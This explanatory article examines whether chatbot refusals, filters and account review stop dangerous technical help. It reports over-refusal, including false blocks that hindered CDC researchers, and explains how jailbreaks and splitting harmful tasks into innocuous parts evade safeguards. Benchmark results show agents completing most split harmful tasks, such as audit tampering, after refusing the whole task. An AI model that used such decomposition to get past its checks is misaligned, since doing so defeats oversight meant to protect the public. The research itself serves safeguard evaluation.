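# Can chatbot refusals stop a user from getting dangerous technical help?

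## How chatbots refuse, and what dangerous help can look like

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, with a conversational interface. The companies that run these services, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or with attacks on computer systems. They enforce these bans mainly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests it classifies as harmful, and content filters. A content filter is a separate classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both, and can block them. The companies also use software and staff to review accounts, and can close them.

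Refusals are easiest to understand when one request contains all the danger, as when someone asks for a weapon recipe and the chatbot declines. In large technical projects, the danger is rarely confined to one request. For example, a leak at a plant that handles hazardous materials could poison the street outside. But planning the plant takes hundreds of questions about floor space, air flow, licences and shift patterns, and most of them could equally be about a brewery or a paint shop. A single question seldom shows whether the plant is lawful or competently planned.

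### What happens to one request

Suppose the planner asks how much fresh air a production room needs. In the autumn of 2026, the planner might have asked GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes its safeguards. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but the September card still gives a detailed public picture of how the layers of safeguards fit together.

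OpenAI trained Astra itself to withhold biological, chemical and cybersecurity content that company policy disallows. A question about fresh air involves no such content, so the model will most likely answer it.

Meanwhile, a two-tier monitor scans the conversation. A fast classifier flags only messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For each flagged message, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner classifies the generated response using a catalogue of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which read numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. When a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a separate check, and then either resumes or stops the text.

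This sorting by topic affects which questions about the plant the monitor is likely to catch. OpenAI lists scaling up a restricted process among the kinds of chemical and biological help that the monitor limits, so a planner who names such a process should trigger it. A question about air changes in a room of a certain size, with no process named, would probably never reach the second tier.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company's filters also check requests and answers in real time. What happens after a block varies. On Claude Fable 5, when the classifier triggers a block, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological skills, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds such a classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is in scope,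 and use it to produce training examples. They then train the classifier on those examples and test it. They also leave a safety margin by having the classifier block some requests that are very likely innocent.

A safety margin causes false blocks, in which a safeguard stops a legitimate request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules in August 2026 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own testing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. False blocks can affect the very people society wants to help. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

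Filters also protect only the traffic they run on. In February, Anthropic listed usage rules, refusal training and reporting channels for its less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, but no real-time classifier. It had also granted up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, and exempted a separate product for US government users with security clearances. In August, the company's next risk report disclosed a larger gap in which contractor traffic had bypassed the filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

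The last layer acts after the answer has gone out. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Reviewers look for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation across many exchanges. The company can then watch the account more closely, switch it to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. For flagged users, it can also turn on a more conservative version of the refusals Astra learned in training. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service.

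In the February report, Anthropic said it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which scans conversations afterward for ways around the filters, because the results were not actionable enough. But it does investigate accounts, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that its staff disrupted and, where they thought it appropriate, reported to authorities.

### From flat refusal to a general answer

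A chatbot first learns from a very large body of text. Its developers next show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it write its own answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). Refusal training uses both of these methods.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to refuse. Developers attached the relevant safety policy to each prompt and had a model reason about the policy before answering. A second model discarded the unsafe answers. The developers then trained on the remaining answers with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the finished model would apply the rules without having them in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model was rewarded for refusing when it should.

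Under that scheme, the model complies in full with requests it classifies as acceptable and refuses the rest. Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, show a weakness of this approach with two prompts to o3 requesting the same technical information from pyrotechnics. The first read like a neutral calculation, and o3 answered it completely. The second sounded slightly more like misuse, and o3 refused in one sentence. The model had learned to classify the intent a prompt implied, so a change of tone was enough to turn a full answer into a refusal.

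OpenAI's replacement, which it built into GPT-5 in August 2025, is called safe-completion training. It shifts the test from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer. The model learns to respond in one of three ways: a full answer where the request is harmless, a general answer without operational detail where the content is restricted, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. Two scores between 0 and 1 then set the reward for each response:

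reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however useful the answer was. Smaller violations lower the safety score less. A response can score well on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider goals with sound alternatives. In an invented example, a detailed answer to a borderline question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.2. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An overview that leaves out the working details and points to a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Over many rounds, the model drifts towards answers like this overview.

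The policy behind the safety score also changed. The older rule depended on whether a user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means that the response would make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting count heavily, and broad descriptions count much less. However, if a user openly states a wish to do harm, the model should decline to give even information it would otherwise provide.

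OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained this way, gave safe responses more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those where the answer could serve legitimate or harmful purposes) and by 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in much besides their safety training, so the company also compared two models that differed only in that training. The safety gains were smaller in this comparison. Safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on others, with a slight drop on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time, and the other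 model's 30 percent of the time. The matched comparison suggests that the method improves helpfulness more than safety.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Safe completion is still in use at OpenAI, which reports it as the main safety measure for Astra and tests it on the model alone, with the filters off. On dual-use biology prompts, Astra scored 0.970 for safety, up from 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score for not refusing benign biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Outside researchers have also taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but tries to make its responses to them more constructive.

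### Two people planning the same plant

Two people could have the same floor plan for the plant. One owns a small firm with a lawful product but has planned badly: the unit is cheap and beside a row of houses, the fan was bought for another job, and none of the four employees has run such an operation before. The other intends to make something illegal and keep it hidden.

The owner and the covert producer could type identical questions about siting, ventilation, permits or staffing. The owner has to learn how far the building must stand from homes and whether fire engines can reach it, while the covert producer cares about siting because neighbours might notice the work. Both need ventilation that gives workers breathable air. Permits matter to the owner because he must obtain them, and to the covert producer because inspectors might discover him. Both have to work out how many workers they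 need.

A refusal treats the owner and the covert producer alike, but it hurts the owner. He has a lease and a delivery date, and if the chatbot won't discuss ventilation, he will probably carry on with the fan he has. He needs frank safety advice, even if that means being told that the building is unsuitable and that he should hire an engineer before spending more money. Safe-completion training suits him well in principle, since it rewards that kind of answer. However, the covert producer gets the same answer, which may keep his workers alive long enough to finish production.

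Legitimate and dangerous work are even harder to tell apart in biology. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and that sophisticated actors exploit this resemblance by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

The two planners' questions eventually differ, because the covert producer needs to know how to make the forbidden product and perhaps how to hide that he is making it. Refusal training and filters target those questions and have their best chance of working there. But he may already have the answers from somewhere else and want the chatbot's help only with the surrounding engineering.

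Asking users about their purpose helps a little. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. The owner would benefit, because a chatbot that has been told about the houses next door can include them in its warnings, but a covert producer can lie. This is one reason both companies have begun to check who is asking as well as what they ask. OpenAI offers some dual-use biology and cybersecurity help to organisations that pass an institutional review, reasoning that the same question can deserve different answers when it comes from a verified laboratory and from an anonymous account.

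### Harm that no single answer contains

Harm in aggregate is harm that arises only when someone combines several answers, none of them harmful alone, as the covert producer could with his fifty unobjectionable answers. OpenAI includes it in its threat model for computer attacks, writing that a user can "combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products ..."

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts that are each acceptable when seen alone. People often do this with no intent to deceive. The owner asks about the fan on Monday and the night shift on Thursday because those questions come up on different days as he plans. Combining the answers can also cause harm that nobody intended. The chatbot's ventilation advice may be right for a small trial batch and its staffing advice right for full production. If he follows both, he could have an accident because the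 ventilation is inadequate for full production.

Safe-completion training, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, does not directly address this problem, because the reward scores one response to one prompt and does not account for what a user has gathered from other conversations. A correct and complete answer about fresh air scores near 1 for both safety and helpfulness, as it should when judged by itself.

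The same limit applies to any stateless safeguard, one that judges each request without regard to earlier ones. A stateful safeguard judges a request together with earlier requests, from one user or from many. The difference is partly a matter of degree. A filter that reads a whole conversation is stateful only until the user opens a new chat, and account review covers a longer history but doesn't connect it to the user's second account. Deployed systems now mix the two kinds of safeguard. In tests of conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message revealed the risk, OpenAI also ran Astra with what it calls safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Experiments on stateful defences can measure how well linking requests works.

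Developers disagree, at least in emphasis, about how serious the problem is. Anthropic considered an attacker who learns what he needs through questions on seemingly benign topics, and judged success unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to limit such tactics, though it didn't explain how. It also expects a non-expert working on a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and OpenAI reasons similarly about repeated troubleshooting. A long project gives a safeguard many chances to catch someone, but only if the queries carry a recognisable sign of the goal. Anthropic's confidence rests on refusal lines that it calls "quite broad" within biology, and a question about shift patterns lies well outside them.

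### Refusal, information and ability

Much confusion about safeguards comes from failing to distinguish whether the model refused, whether the user got the information anyway, and whether having it changed what the user could do.

Refusal is the easiest part of this question to measure. Testers send a model a set of harmful tasks and report the refusal rate, the share it declines to help with. This rate is weak evidence of whether a user could still get help by rewording the question, splitting it up, trying another company's chatbot or going to a library.

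Red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a system fail, checks whether the user gets the information. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test tasks they complete despite the safeguards. They often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get around refusal training and filters. The covert producer who asks fifty ordinary questions may not need a jailbreak if the safeguards permit every question.

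Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI than with the next best resource, usually the internet. In an Anthropic trial, people spent two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for the trial, so the result shows how much the model can help, but not whether a member of the public could have obtained that help.

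A chatbot's refusals don't reliably show how much it knows or how much it helps. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI recorded a score of 63 percent for Astra's actual answers, and 90 percent if every refusal and partial answer counted as correct. The higher score is an upper bound, but it shows how much refusals can conceal about a model's knowledge. A chatbot might also answer every question the covert producer asks without bringing him closer to a working plant, because engineering handbooks contain the same answers or because he cannot get the materials, money or skilled workers. Or a refusal rate might count a chatbot as successful for refusing his one explicit question, which he had already settled elsewhere, even though it saved him months on everything else.

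The evidence for industrial plants is mostly indirect, because published safeguard tests deal chiefly with biology, computer security and violent attacks. OpenAI drew its fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra from the same fields. Even chemistry gets less attention than biology. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as one category but uses biological tests as the indicator for both, since it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Anthropic gives priority to pathogens with pandemic potential because it believes that chemical attacks would have to be numerous to reach catastrophic scale and that defenders could detect some of them along the way. These priorities are reasonable, but they mean that a safeguard can do very well in the published tests while nobody outside the company knows how it handles a long series of questions about an industrial plant.

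## Benchmarks that ask for the same task whole and in parts

A refusal benchmark consists of a fixed set of requests and a grader that sorts the tested model's responses into refusals and answers. The grader may be a person, a list of stock phrases or another language model. Most benchmarks ask for each harmful task as a whole. A few newer ones also ask for the same task in parts, which is closer to how people plan an industrial plant.

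### What goes into a refusal rate

A harmful set should contain only requests that a careful model would decline. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI checked this by asking four recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to label 360 requests about chemistry, biology, nuclear material, explosives and computer attacks. In 1,439 of 1,440 cases, the model labelled the request harmful or a filter blocked it. Results from such a set are easy to interpret because nobody disputes the right response. But the danger in each request is obvious, unlike in most of the covert producer's questions.

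The crudest graders search each response for phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with judgments of the full response and finds that it can overstate or understate the refusal rate. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, above the 20.9 percent from full-response judgments, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0 percent, below the 11.5 percent from full-response judgments, because that model declines in a conversational tone that the phrase list misses.

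Even with perfect grading, a model can reach a refusal rate of 100 percent by refusing everything, so testers also check for false blocks, using harmless requests that look like harmful ones. XSTest, the earliest benchmark of this kind, has 250 hand-written safe requests, and OR-Bench has 80,000. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on both kinds of request. It found almost no relation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and still complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on both measures. A sample of 21 models could miss a moderate correlation in either direction, and the earlier OR-Bench paper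 reported that safer models do refuse more harmless requests. Still, the Airavata result shows that a model can have a high refusal rate and provide poor protection.

The measured rate of false blocks also depends heavily on the test. On XSTest, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, current models refuse between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the safe requests, so the test hardly separates them any more. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, the same models refuse between 15.2 and 45.2 percent. Those figures cover only refusals that the model itself writes. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4 percent of the harmless requests before Claude Opus 5 could answer, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Nearly three quarters of the false blocks therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model would not have removed those.

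In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether models refuse the right things. They work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into refusals of routine biology questions themselves. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the protein, from a harmless human one to one that regulators treat as dangerous. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. The researchers scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless versions from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, which refused about 95 percent of all prompts, can hardly score above 0.15 on this measure. Even the riskiest versions describe legitimate research, so a model can raise its score by refusing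 some scientists who have good reasons to ask.

As a separate check, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 requests that any model ought to decline and sent each one five times. GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. A user refused by Claude could take the same request to any of those three.

### Compliant answers that are useless, and hedged ones that help

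In the early 2020s, papers on jailbreaks often reported attack success rates close to 100 percent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, suspected that many of those successes were worthless. They tried to reproduce a claim that a translation-based jailbreak worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4, and found that the model stopped refusing but gave mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

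Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore scores what the answer is worth as well as whether the model gave one. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ratings combine as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores 0. An answer that is vague (0.25) but fairly convincing (0.75) scores 0.5. A confident but nonsensical answer with no detail scores close to 0.

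Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and compared several graders with the median human rating. Phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.484 on average, almost half the scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. The researchers also found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which is one reason for the inflated success rates. When they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, the jailbreaks that were best at suppressing refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when the researchers disguised them in the same ways.

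That finding is only partly reassuring, because a few jailbreaks kept the quality of the answers high. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models tested. A high score doesn't show uplift, however, because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, partly so that publishing the answers would do no damage. A full score means that the safeguard failed, but the answer may have saved the user only an hour.

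The opposite mistake is to count a hedged answer as a refusal. StrongREJECT's grading instructions, reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), are to ignore disclaimers and warnings in most cases, so a lecture followed by a full answer gets the full score. Weidener and colleagues graded compliance on five levels instead of two and found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged on the riskiest prompts but still gave partial help. A yes-or-no count records these partial answers as "answered" or "refused", depending on the grader. The problem has grown since OpenAI adopted safe-completion training, because the developer now often wants the model to give a general answer without working details. Whether such an answer helps the covert producer depends on how much he already knows.

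In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded the same eight attacks on three small models using different methods. A translation attack ranked first by phrase matching, with 144 successes in 150 cases. It ranked last, with 4 successes, when a newer language model applied StrongREJECT's instructions. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses had only translated the request back into English.

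*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six current graders with human labels on two sets of responses. JADES, which breaks the forbidden request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, did best. It matched the human labels on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second, compared with 89.5 and 93.0 percent for StrongREJECT. JADES's developers built the first set, which could have favoured their grader, but JADES also led on the second, which a rival grader's developers built. Its lead on the first set amounts to about 11 responses out of 400, and the responses came from models that are now old. JADES is the most likely successor to StrongREJECT, though it refines the same idea of grading an answer by its useful content.

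A low success rate can mislead as well, if the tester asked only once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal now and an answer later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 90 does is about 60 percent. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2, a model from 2023, answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Every request got through at least once when judged by phrase matching, and half did when judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. A benchmark that samples one response per request would have missed most of these cases. On a commercial service, though, sending the same harmful request 100 times also makes a user easier for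 account reviewers to notice.

### The origin of the split-task test

All the graders above score responses to a single request. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) instead tests whether an attacker can get a harmful product by dividing the work among models, even if nobody jailbreaks the capable model and it never produces anything harmful.

Building on a theoretical argument by Glukhov and colleagues about the limits of filters, they argue that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A leading model will do the hard part, and a weaker model with loose safeguards can do the rest. In their experiments, an attacker with a fixed strategy and access to one model of each kind succeeds if the final output meets a set standard.

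The largest experiment had 300 tasks, each of which was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, completed none alone because it almost always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, seldom refused but completed only 2.0 percent because it wasn't good enough. Together, the two models completed 42.7 percent.

This jump could have come from using the stronger model or from dividing the task into smaller pieces, which might help any model. To find out, Jones and colleagues also had each model do the divided task alone. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3 percent that way, which means the large gain came from Claude's contribution.

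The control gave less clear results on other tasks. On 130 tasks that involved writing hacking scripts, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model, completed 3.8 percent of the whole tasks and 10.8 percent of the divided ones on its own. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised the second figure to 13.1 percent, a difference well within the margin of error, so most of the improvement came from dividing the tasks. Mistral 7B, another weak model, wrote the flawed programs 24.3 percent of the time when the researchers simply asked for them, and adding Opus roughly doubled that to 49.7 percent.

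GPT-4 graded all the code by reading it, because the researchers could not afford experts for thousands of outputs. Some of the researchers said they found the grading hard themselves. Grading errors could shift any of these figures by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 3 percent to 43 percent.

### DecompBench: 253 tasks, whole and split

Jones and colleagues tested single outputs such as a script or an image. Many models now also work as agents that operate software and carry out a job over many steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark that tests what agents do with harmful jobs given first whole and then in parts.

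A task had to meet four conditions. The whole task had to be plainly harmful. It had to need several dependent steps. Each part had to be harmless when read alone, though the parts together completed the task. The whole task also had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, because an attacker who could use that model would have no reason to split the task.

The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand and expanded them into 253 tasks in a simulated office with databases, code repositories, cloud storage and a chat system. Tampering with audit records makes up 24.5 percent of the tasks and financial crime 22.1 percent. The rest include data theft, harassment, sabotage and social engineering. GPT-4o split the tasks into 1,522 parts, about six per task. To check the third condition, the researchers showed each part on its own to three safety classifiers, which labelled between 96.5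 and 97.3 percent harmless.

For the split version, the researchers gave the agent the parts in order and cleared the conversation history after each one, as if every part came from a new account. Changes to the files and databases stayed in place, though, so the harm could build up in the simulated office. This is about the hardest case for a stateless safeguard. DecompBench was not built to test stateful defences, but another benchmark for them exists.

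Kothamasu and colleagues counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any of its parts. They counted a task as completed only if it passed every checkpoint, such as whether a certain record had appeared in a database. Fixed rules decided about three quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o judged all or part of the others. In a sample of 150, its judgments matched one researcher's 91 percent of the time.

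| Agent | Whole tasks refused (%) | Split tasks refused (%) | Whole tasks completed (%) | Split tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

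Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten whole tasks and completed almost none. Given the same tasks in parts, they refused 5.5 to 16.6 percent and completed 42.7 to 68.3 percent. The exception, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open-weight model with weak refusal training. It refused fewer whole tasks, so its refusal rate had less room to drop.

The refusal rates for split tasks may make the agent look more cautious than it was, since it had about six chances to decline each task. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 42 of the 253 split tasks. If it declined a single part each time, it refused fewer than 3 percent of the parts. The safety classifiers had flagged roughly the same share as harmful, between 41 and 53 parts. If these were the parts GPT-5.6 Sol declined, it refused only tasks that had been split carelessly, and a more careful split would have brought its refusals close to zero.

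Refusals accounted for between 2.8 and 32.1 percent of the failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried to do the work and got it wrong, for example by misusing a service, losing a value that an earlier part had produced, or forging an implausible record. No single cause explained more than 30 percent of any agent's execution errors. For GPT-5 mini, 57 percent of first errors came in the last third of the sequence. The agents' mistakes protected the simulated office more than their refusals did, and a company can't count on its agents continuing to make those mistakes.

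The larger models did worse on the split tasks, however. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5 mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. After reading the logs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Extra refusals also explain some of the gap, at most 11 of the 20 points for the OpenAI models and at most 8 of the 25 for the Anthropic models.

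### How much of the jump comes from the refusals

Splitting a task makes it easier as well as less likely to be refused, so the rise from 0 to 68 percent may overstate how much harm refusals prevented on the whole tasks. GPT-5 mini attempted the roughly 12 percent of whole tasks that it didn't refuse and failed all of them. It might have completed very few whole tasks even with no refusals.

Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted most tasks in both forms, so its results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. It completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks it didn't refuse and about 33 percent of the split ones. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different tasks, but it suggests that splitting tasks raised this agent's completion rate by roughly half, independent of any safeguard.

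A more serious gap concerns the condition that whole tasks must be too hard for a weak model. Kothamasu and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal training had been removed. Given the whole tasks, it refused none, completed none, and passed only 5.9 percent of the checkpoints. But they never tested it on the split tasks, a control that Jones and colleagues had used two years earlier.

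Without that control, nobody can tell whether an attacker needs GPT-5 or Claude for these jobs. If the weak model could complete many of the split tasks, the attacker would gain little from fooling a better one, and better refusals at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't stop him. The results for the other open-weight models give some support to this possibility. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model by current standards, completed 32.0 percent of the split tasks. The much larger GLM-5.3 completed 53.0 percent, more than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run these two models privately, without company filters or account reviews.

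Another reason for caution is that Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to split into harmless pieces, so the benchmark shows what happens when a clean split exists but not how often one exists. They also ran three of the agents on 365 tasks from MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark whose tasks were not designed to be split. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals fell from 54.5 to 19.5 percent, and its completion rate rose from 31.8 to 44.7 percent. GPT-5 mini's refusals fell only by about half, from 46.0 to 24.4 percent. These changes are in the same direction as in DecompBench but much smaller.

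A lesser limitation is that the researchers ran GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 only once each, to save money. With 253 tasks, chance could move a completion rate by about 6 percentage points either way, so the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in the table is uncertain. But a fall in refusals from over 90 percent to under 17 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

### From a simulated office to a plant

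None of the 253 tasks involves engineering. An agent in DecompBench acts directly on databases and files, and a task is complete when the right records are in place. The user needs no skill beyond passing on the instructions. A chatbot that helps plan a plant produces only text, and somebody still has to buy equipment, hire people and get the process working.

The finding about refusals probably applies to the covert producer better than the finding about completion does. A question about air changes in a room shows even less sign of harm than most of the parts in DecompBench. On this evidence, a chatbot that would refuse to help if he described his project openly would still answer most of his questions about it.

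Completing the task is harder for a covert producer than it was for the agents in the benchmark. GPT-4o was given the whole harmful task and a description of the office before it produced the parts, so every agent worked from a ready-made plan, whereas the covert producer has to know which questions to ask. The simulated office also connected the parts, because each one picked up the files and records left by the previous one. In the plant, the producer has to carry every answer into the next question himself and notice when two answers rest on different assumptions.

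## What theory says a filter can and cannot know

The agents in DecompBench refused few of the split tasks. Two theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that the problem is only poor current safeguards, which a better filter would fix. One shows that a service can guarantee a limit on what many harmless answers reveal together only by becoming less useful to honest users. The other shows that even a filter that interprets every request perfectly cannot identify who will combine the answers.

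### Measuring what several answers reveal together

Jailbreak tests assume an attacker who succeeds only if the model writes something forbidden. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls him a security adversary and contrasts him with an inferential adversary, who wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question. Each reply he gets can be harmless, as long as the replies together bring him closer to that answer. The covert producer with his fifty ordinary questions is an inferential adversary.

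Their measure of harm is therefore a change in belief. Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before he asks anything, and p_after the probability he gives to it once he has read all the replies. Then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how much his confidence has grown in relative terms. The factor in front discounts growth that leaves him almost as ignorant as before. Going from 10 to 90 percent and going from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02. If a question has several forbidden answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them. Becoming sure of a harmless answer adds nothing. (The standard quantity in information theory, mutual information, would count that as a gain too.)

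To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues took 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that at least one safety classifier had labelled unsafe. A small model, acting as the attacker, could ask a much larger model behind filters up to six questions before answering the original one. Splitting the question into harmless parts gave the small model more information than a standard automated jailbreak did, and set off the filters less often. In an earlier run, reported in the paper's first version (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), leakage on the biology questions with one of the attacking models averaged 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for the jailbreak. The filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per split attack and 1.15 per jailbreak, out of about six. On the chemistry questions, splitting's advantage with the same model was small enough to be due to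 chance.

Splitting a question didn't always work. Some questions ask for a single fact that nobody can infer from related facts, so the only useful question is the forbidden one. In other cases, the small model left out context that the larger one needed. The test is also little evidence of practical ability, since picking the right option out of four is very different from carrying out a project, and subject experts had not considered these questions dangerous in themselves.

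### What a guarantee costs honest users

Suppose a service wants to promise that nobody can learn too much from it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the service holds the expected leakage of every single answer to at most ε, then k answers together leak at most

k × ε + a term for how far the answers depend on one another

The extra term is zero in simple cases, such as when the model's replies involve no randomness. The limit ε has to hold for every question a user might ask and every state of prior knowledge the service wants to guard against.

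One way to meet such a limit is to answer at random. The service returns the real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where

t = ε / (leakage of the most revealing single answer)

or 1 if that ratio is above 1. Blanks are no use to anyone, so the service's usefulness falls to the fraction t of what it was. In an invented example, the service allows a total leakage of 1 over fifty answers, which leaves 0.02 for each. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.2, then t is 0.1 and nine questions in ten get a blank. The owner of the small firm gets as many blanks as the covert producer.

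No company would run a chatbot like this, and Glukhov and colleagues offer the scheme only as an illustration. But they also prove a limit that applies to every scheme that keeps the promise, however clever it is. What an honest user can learn from a reply is at most

ε + what the forbidden answer leaves open about his question + what the reply teaches about permitted answers to the forbidden question

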